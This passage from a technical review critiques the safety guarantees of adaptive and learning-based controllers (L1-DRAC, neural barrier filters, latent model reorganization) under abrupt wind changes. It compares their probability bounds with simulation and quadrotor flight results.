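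Adaptation makes the cart safer between switches but not at the switch itself. When the wind drops and the noisier regime B begins, the ordinary cart has a 0.8% risk on the first step. The adaptive cart starts from the middle, but it still corrects for the old wind. This correction pushes it to about −0.8, and its risk is also 0.8%.

Averaging the last ten pushes makes the cart react less to noise, but it makes the switch much worse because the outdated correction takes ten steps to fade. The cart's average position reaches −1.2 at the third step, where the chance that it is beyond the edge is about 7%, compared with a corresponding risk of 0.09% for the ordinary controller.

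The correction is also limited because it relies on the side wind having a mean that persists from one step to the next. In the severe storm, the pushes have mean zero and each is independent of the last, so a controller can learn only their size. The lower bound of 61% for twenty storm steps holds for every controller, including adaptive ones.

### Keeping the distribution of states in a tube

*L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) uses L1 adaptive control, which keeps estimation and control separate. A predictor simulates the plant using the current disturbance estimate. At regular intervals, an adaptation law updates the estimate from the gap between the predicted and actual states. A low-pass filter then passes only the slower part of the correction to the plant.

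The guarantee compares a nominal system, which follows the designer's model, with the true system, whose average velocity and noise differ from that model in unknown ways. At every moment up to the horizon, the Wasserstein distance between the two systems' state distributions is meant to stay below a radius ρ that the designer can compute in advance. Over time, the distributions within ρ of the nominal one form a tube around it. The guarantee uses neither samples of the disturbance nor a learned model.

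From such a tube we can derive a bound on the probability of failure at any single moment. We can pair the true and nominal states so that their root-mean-square distance is at most ρ. If the true state is unsafe, either the nominal state is within distance d of the unsafe set or the two states are more than d apart. By Markov's inequality, the probability that they are more than d apart is at most (ρ/d)². In calm weather the cart is practically never more than 0.5 from the middle, so we can take d = 1.5. A radius of ρ = 0.2 then gives a risk of at most 1.8% at any one step.

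The bound weakens quickly over a whole run. Adding the risks from twenty steps gives 36%, and in continuous time there are infinitely many moments to add. Gahlawat and colleagues note that the tube is not a set of distributions over whole paths. Their theory also allows higher-order distances, which give large deviations more weight. If the fourth-order distance is at most 0.2, the risk per step falls to about 0.03% and the sum over twenty steps to about 0.7%. A supermartingale certificate avoids the addition because it follows the path up to the first failure.

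The theory requires the unknown errors to be Lipschitz continuous in time, with constants that the designer knows. An instantaneous switch from calm to storm violates this whatever the constants. Real wind takes a moment to rise, so one could model a switch as a steep ramp, but the designer would then need to know beforehand constants that cover the steepest possible ramp. The controller also cannot cancel Brownian noise before it arrives, so a storm that only makes the noise larger widens the tube however good the adaptation is.

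### Learning the disturbance in flight

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani et al., 2026) puts a safety filter around a robot's controller and trains a small neural network during operation to learn the residual, the difference between the real dynamics and the nominal model. A separate program bounds the network's error by weighted conformal prediction, which gives newer errors more weight and takes a high quantile of them as the bound D. The filter then considers only commands that are safe for every residual within D of the network's estimate, and chooses the one closest to the desired command. The filter runs 100 times a second, the error bound is updated ten times a second, and the network is updated twice a second.

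The bound D holds with probability 1 − α for a single prediction, but the filter keeps the robot safe only if D holds all the time. In the simulations 1 − α was 60%, which allows a 40% chance of error per prediction. Adding these chances limits the probability of at least one error to 80% over two predictions, but over three the sum exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The claim of safety "at all time" with a stated probability therefore does not follow from the conformal bound.

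Weighting recent errors more heavily helps with drift, but it cannot account for a jump before it happens. If all the recorded errors come from calm air, any weighted quantile of them reflects only calm air, and the first error in a storm may exceed that quantile almost surely. The bound then widens as storm errors come in, so this method responds with a delay, as a change detector does.

Scoring the network's errors needs the true residual, which nobody observes. One version of the method estimates it from the change in state between two samples. A theorem gives a second version that avoids this approximation:

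D = ½(L_t·l_t + L_h·l_h) + (L_h + 2)q.

Here q bounds the error in the predicted state, L_t and L_h are the Lipschitz constants of the true and learned residuals, and l_t and l_h are those of the true and predicted paths. The proof assumes that the residual can change only as fast as the robot moves, so the wind on a hovering drone would have to be constant. This excludes both jumps and the slowly varying wind for which the method is intended.

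The other problem is that the proof considers predictions one unit of time ahead, but the method uses predictions one sample ahead. If there is a constant, unmodelled acceleration of 5 m/s² and an untrained network predicts zero, all the Lipschitz terms vanish. After a sample of 0.01 seconds, the predicted velocity is wrong by 0.05 m/s. With time in seconds, the formula gives D = 0.1, although the true error is 5. The formula is correct if time is measured in samples.

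In simulation, the controllers performed better than the theory behind them predicts. The robot had to follow a circle that ran inside an obstacle, so the best safe path ran along the obstacle's surface. An unknown sinusoidal force with a period of 6.3 seconds alternately pulled the robot inward and pushed it outward. The table gives averages over ten trials.

| Controller | Distance from the obstacle | Share of time too close |
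|---|---|---|
| Worst-case filter without a learned model | 1.59 m | 0% |
| Earlier adaptive filter, tuned | 0.28 m | 42.5% |
| Neural filter, approximate bound | 0.36 m | 0% |
| Neural filter, bound from the theorem | 2.62 m | 0% |

The version that learns and uses the approximate bound is clearly the best of the four. The version with the theorem's bound stays further away than the filter that learns nothing, so in this test the extra caution needed for the proof outweighed the benefit of learning. The disturbance was a sine wave, which is gentle, and none of the trials contained a sudden switch.

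### Reorganising a learned model after a jump

In *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026) explicitly address abrupt change. Their controller does not observe the state directly. Instead, a neural network condenses past observations into a few latent variables, which are internal and unmeasured, and a planner uses the network's forecasts to choose commands. After each observation, the controller computes a surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability density the model had assigned to that observation. It uses this surprise to update the model and set a safety margin for the planner.

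The first guarantee is that the model's parameters change by no more than a fixed amount per step. This prevents erratic updates but does not directly address safety. The second is that each constraint holds at the next step with probability at least 1 − δ if the margin covers the forecast's standard deviation. For a linear constraint on one variable, a margin of exactly that size leaves a 16% chance of violation, so δ must be at least 0.16 in that case.

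More importantly, that probability comes from the model's own forecast, which is wrong immediately after a jump. The prediction errors that would widen the margin, like a detector's alarm, come only after the new disturbance has begun to act on the system. The theory covers this delay by assuming that the estimation error stays bounded during adaptation, which is what one would want to prove after an abrupt change.

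Some details of the design also work against fast recovery. Nuchkrua and Boonto write that a large surprise speeds up learning, but their theorem limits the step size to η/(1 + surprise), so a surprise of 9 cuts the largest allowed step to a tenth. The steps must also shrink over time so that their squares have a finite sum, which means a controller that has been running for hours will learn slowly when the weather changes. The surprise can also be negative, because a probability density can exceed 1. In calm weather the density of a push near zero is about 4, which makes the surprise −1.4, and a margin proportional to it would be negative. In their simulations with abrupt changes, the controller adapted safely and recovered quickly, so the design may work well in practice, although the theorems do not explain why it should.

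### Flying in real wind

Adaptive controllers were used in flight long before they had probabilistic guarantees. Gahlawat and colleagues list flights of L1 adaptive controllers on a 5.5% scale model of a transport aircraft at NASA, on a Learjet and on several drones. Those flights support the architecture, but they did not test the guarantee about distributions, which came later.

Neural-Fly, an earlier drone controller, learns a correction term for wind and adapts it in flight. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it copes with severe wind, but it first needs about twelve minutes of flight data from a range of wind conditions, and this data, like any log, can miss a regime. For walking robots, Pan and colleagues mention SHIELD, which learns a random error model from physical trajectories and builds it into a barrier function for a humanoid's navigation.

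Their own flight test used a 38-gram quadrotor. Three box fans blew at 7.6 m/s across part of a figure-eight course, and the drone had to keep its centre at least one metre from the centres of two obstacles. Each controller flew for 150 seconds, or about six laps. The fixed worst-case filter kept so far from the obstacles that they call its path overly conservative.

The online version could not adapt until it had collected either 4.2 or 20 seconds of data and trained its first network. The version trained in advance used two recorded flights of 150 seconds each. After training its first network, the online version kept up to a minute of data for training, so for some time after a sudden change in the wind, most of that data would describe the old conditions.

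The drone's velocity estimate was so noisy that the team had to smooth both the measured and the predicted residual with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a signal from noisy measurements. The theorem does not include this filter. The flights also used the approximate error bound instead of the theorem's bound. Because the controller that flew differs from the one in the proof, a successful flight is not evidence that the proof's assumptions hold.

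The fans stood in one place, so the drone met the wind at about the same points on every lap. *VeRecycle* handles this kind of spatial change by marking a region. The quadrotor of Fisac and colleagues faced a switch in time rather than in space, but it could escape by climbing.

A proof would cover every starting state and every sequence of gusts that its assumptions allow, including sequences too rare to wait for in testing. Test flights can cover these cases only by repetition. Ten independent trials without a failure, as in the simulations of Pan and colleagues, are compatible at 95% confidence with a failure probability of up to 26%. Showing at the same confidence that at most one regime switch in twenty leads to a crash takes 59 independent switches without a crash. Flying more laps in the same wind or running the control loop faster does not add independent switches.
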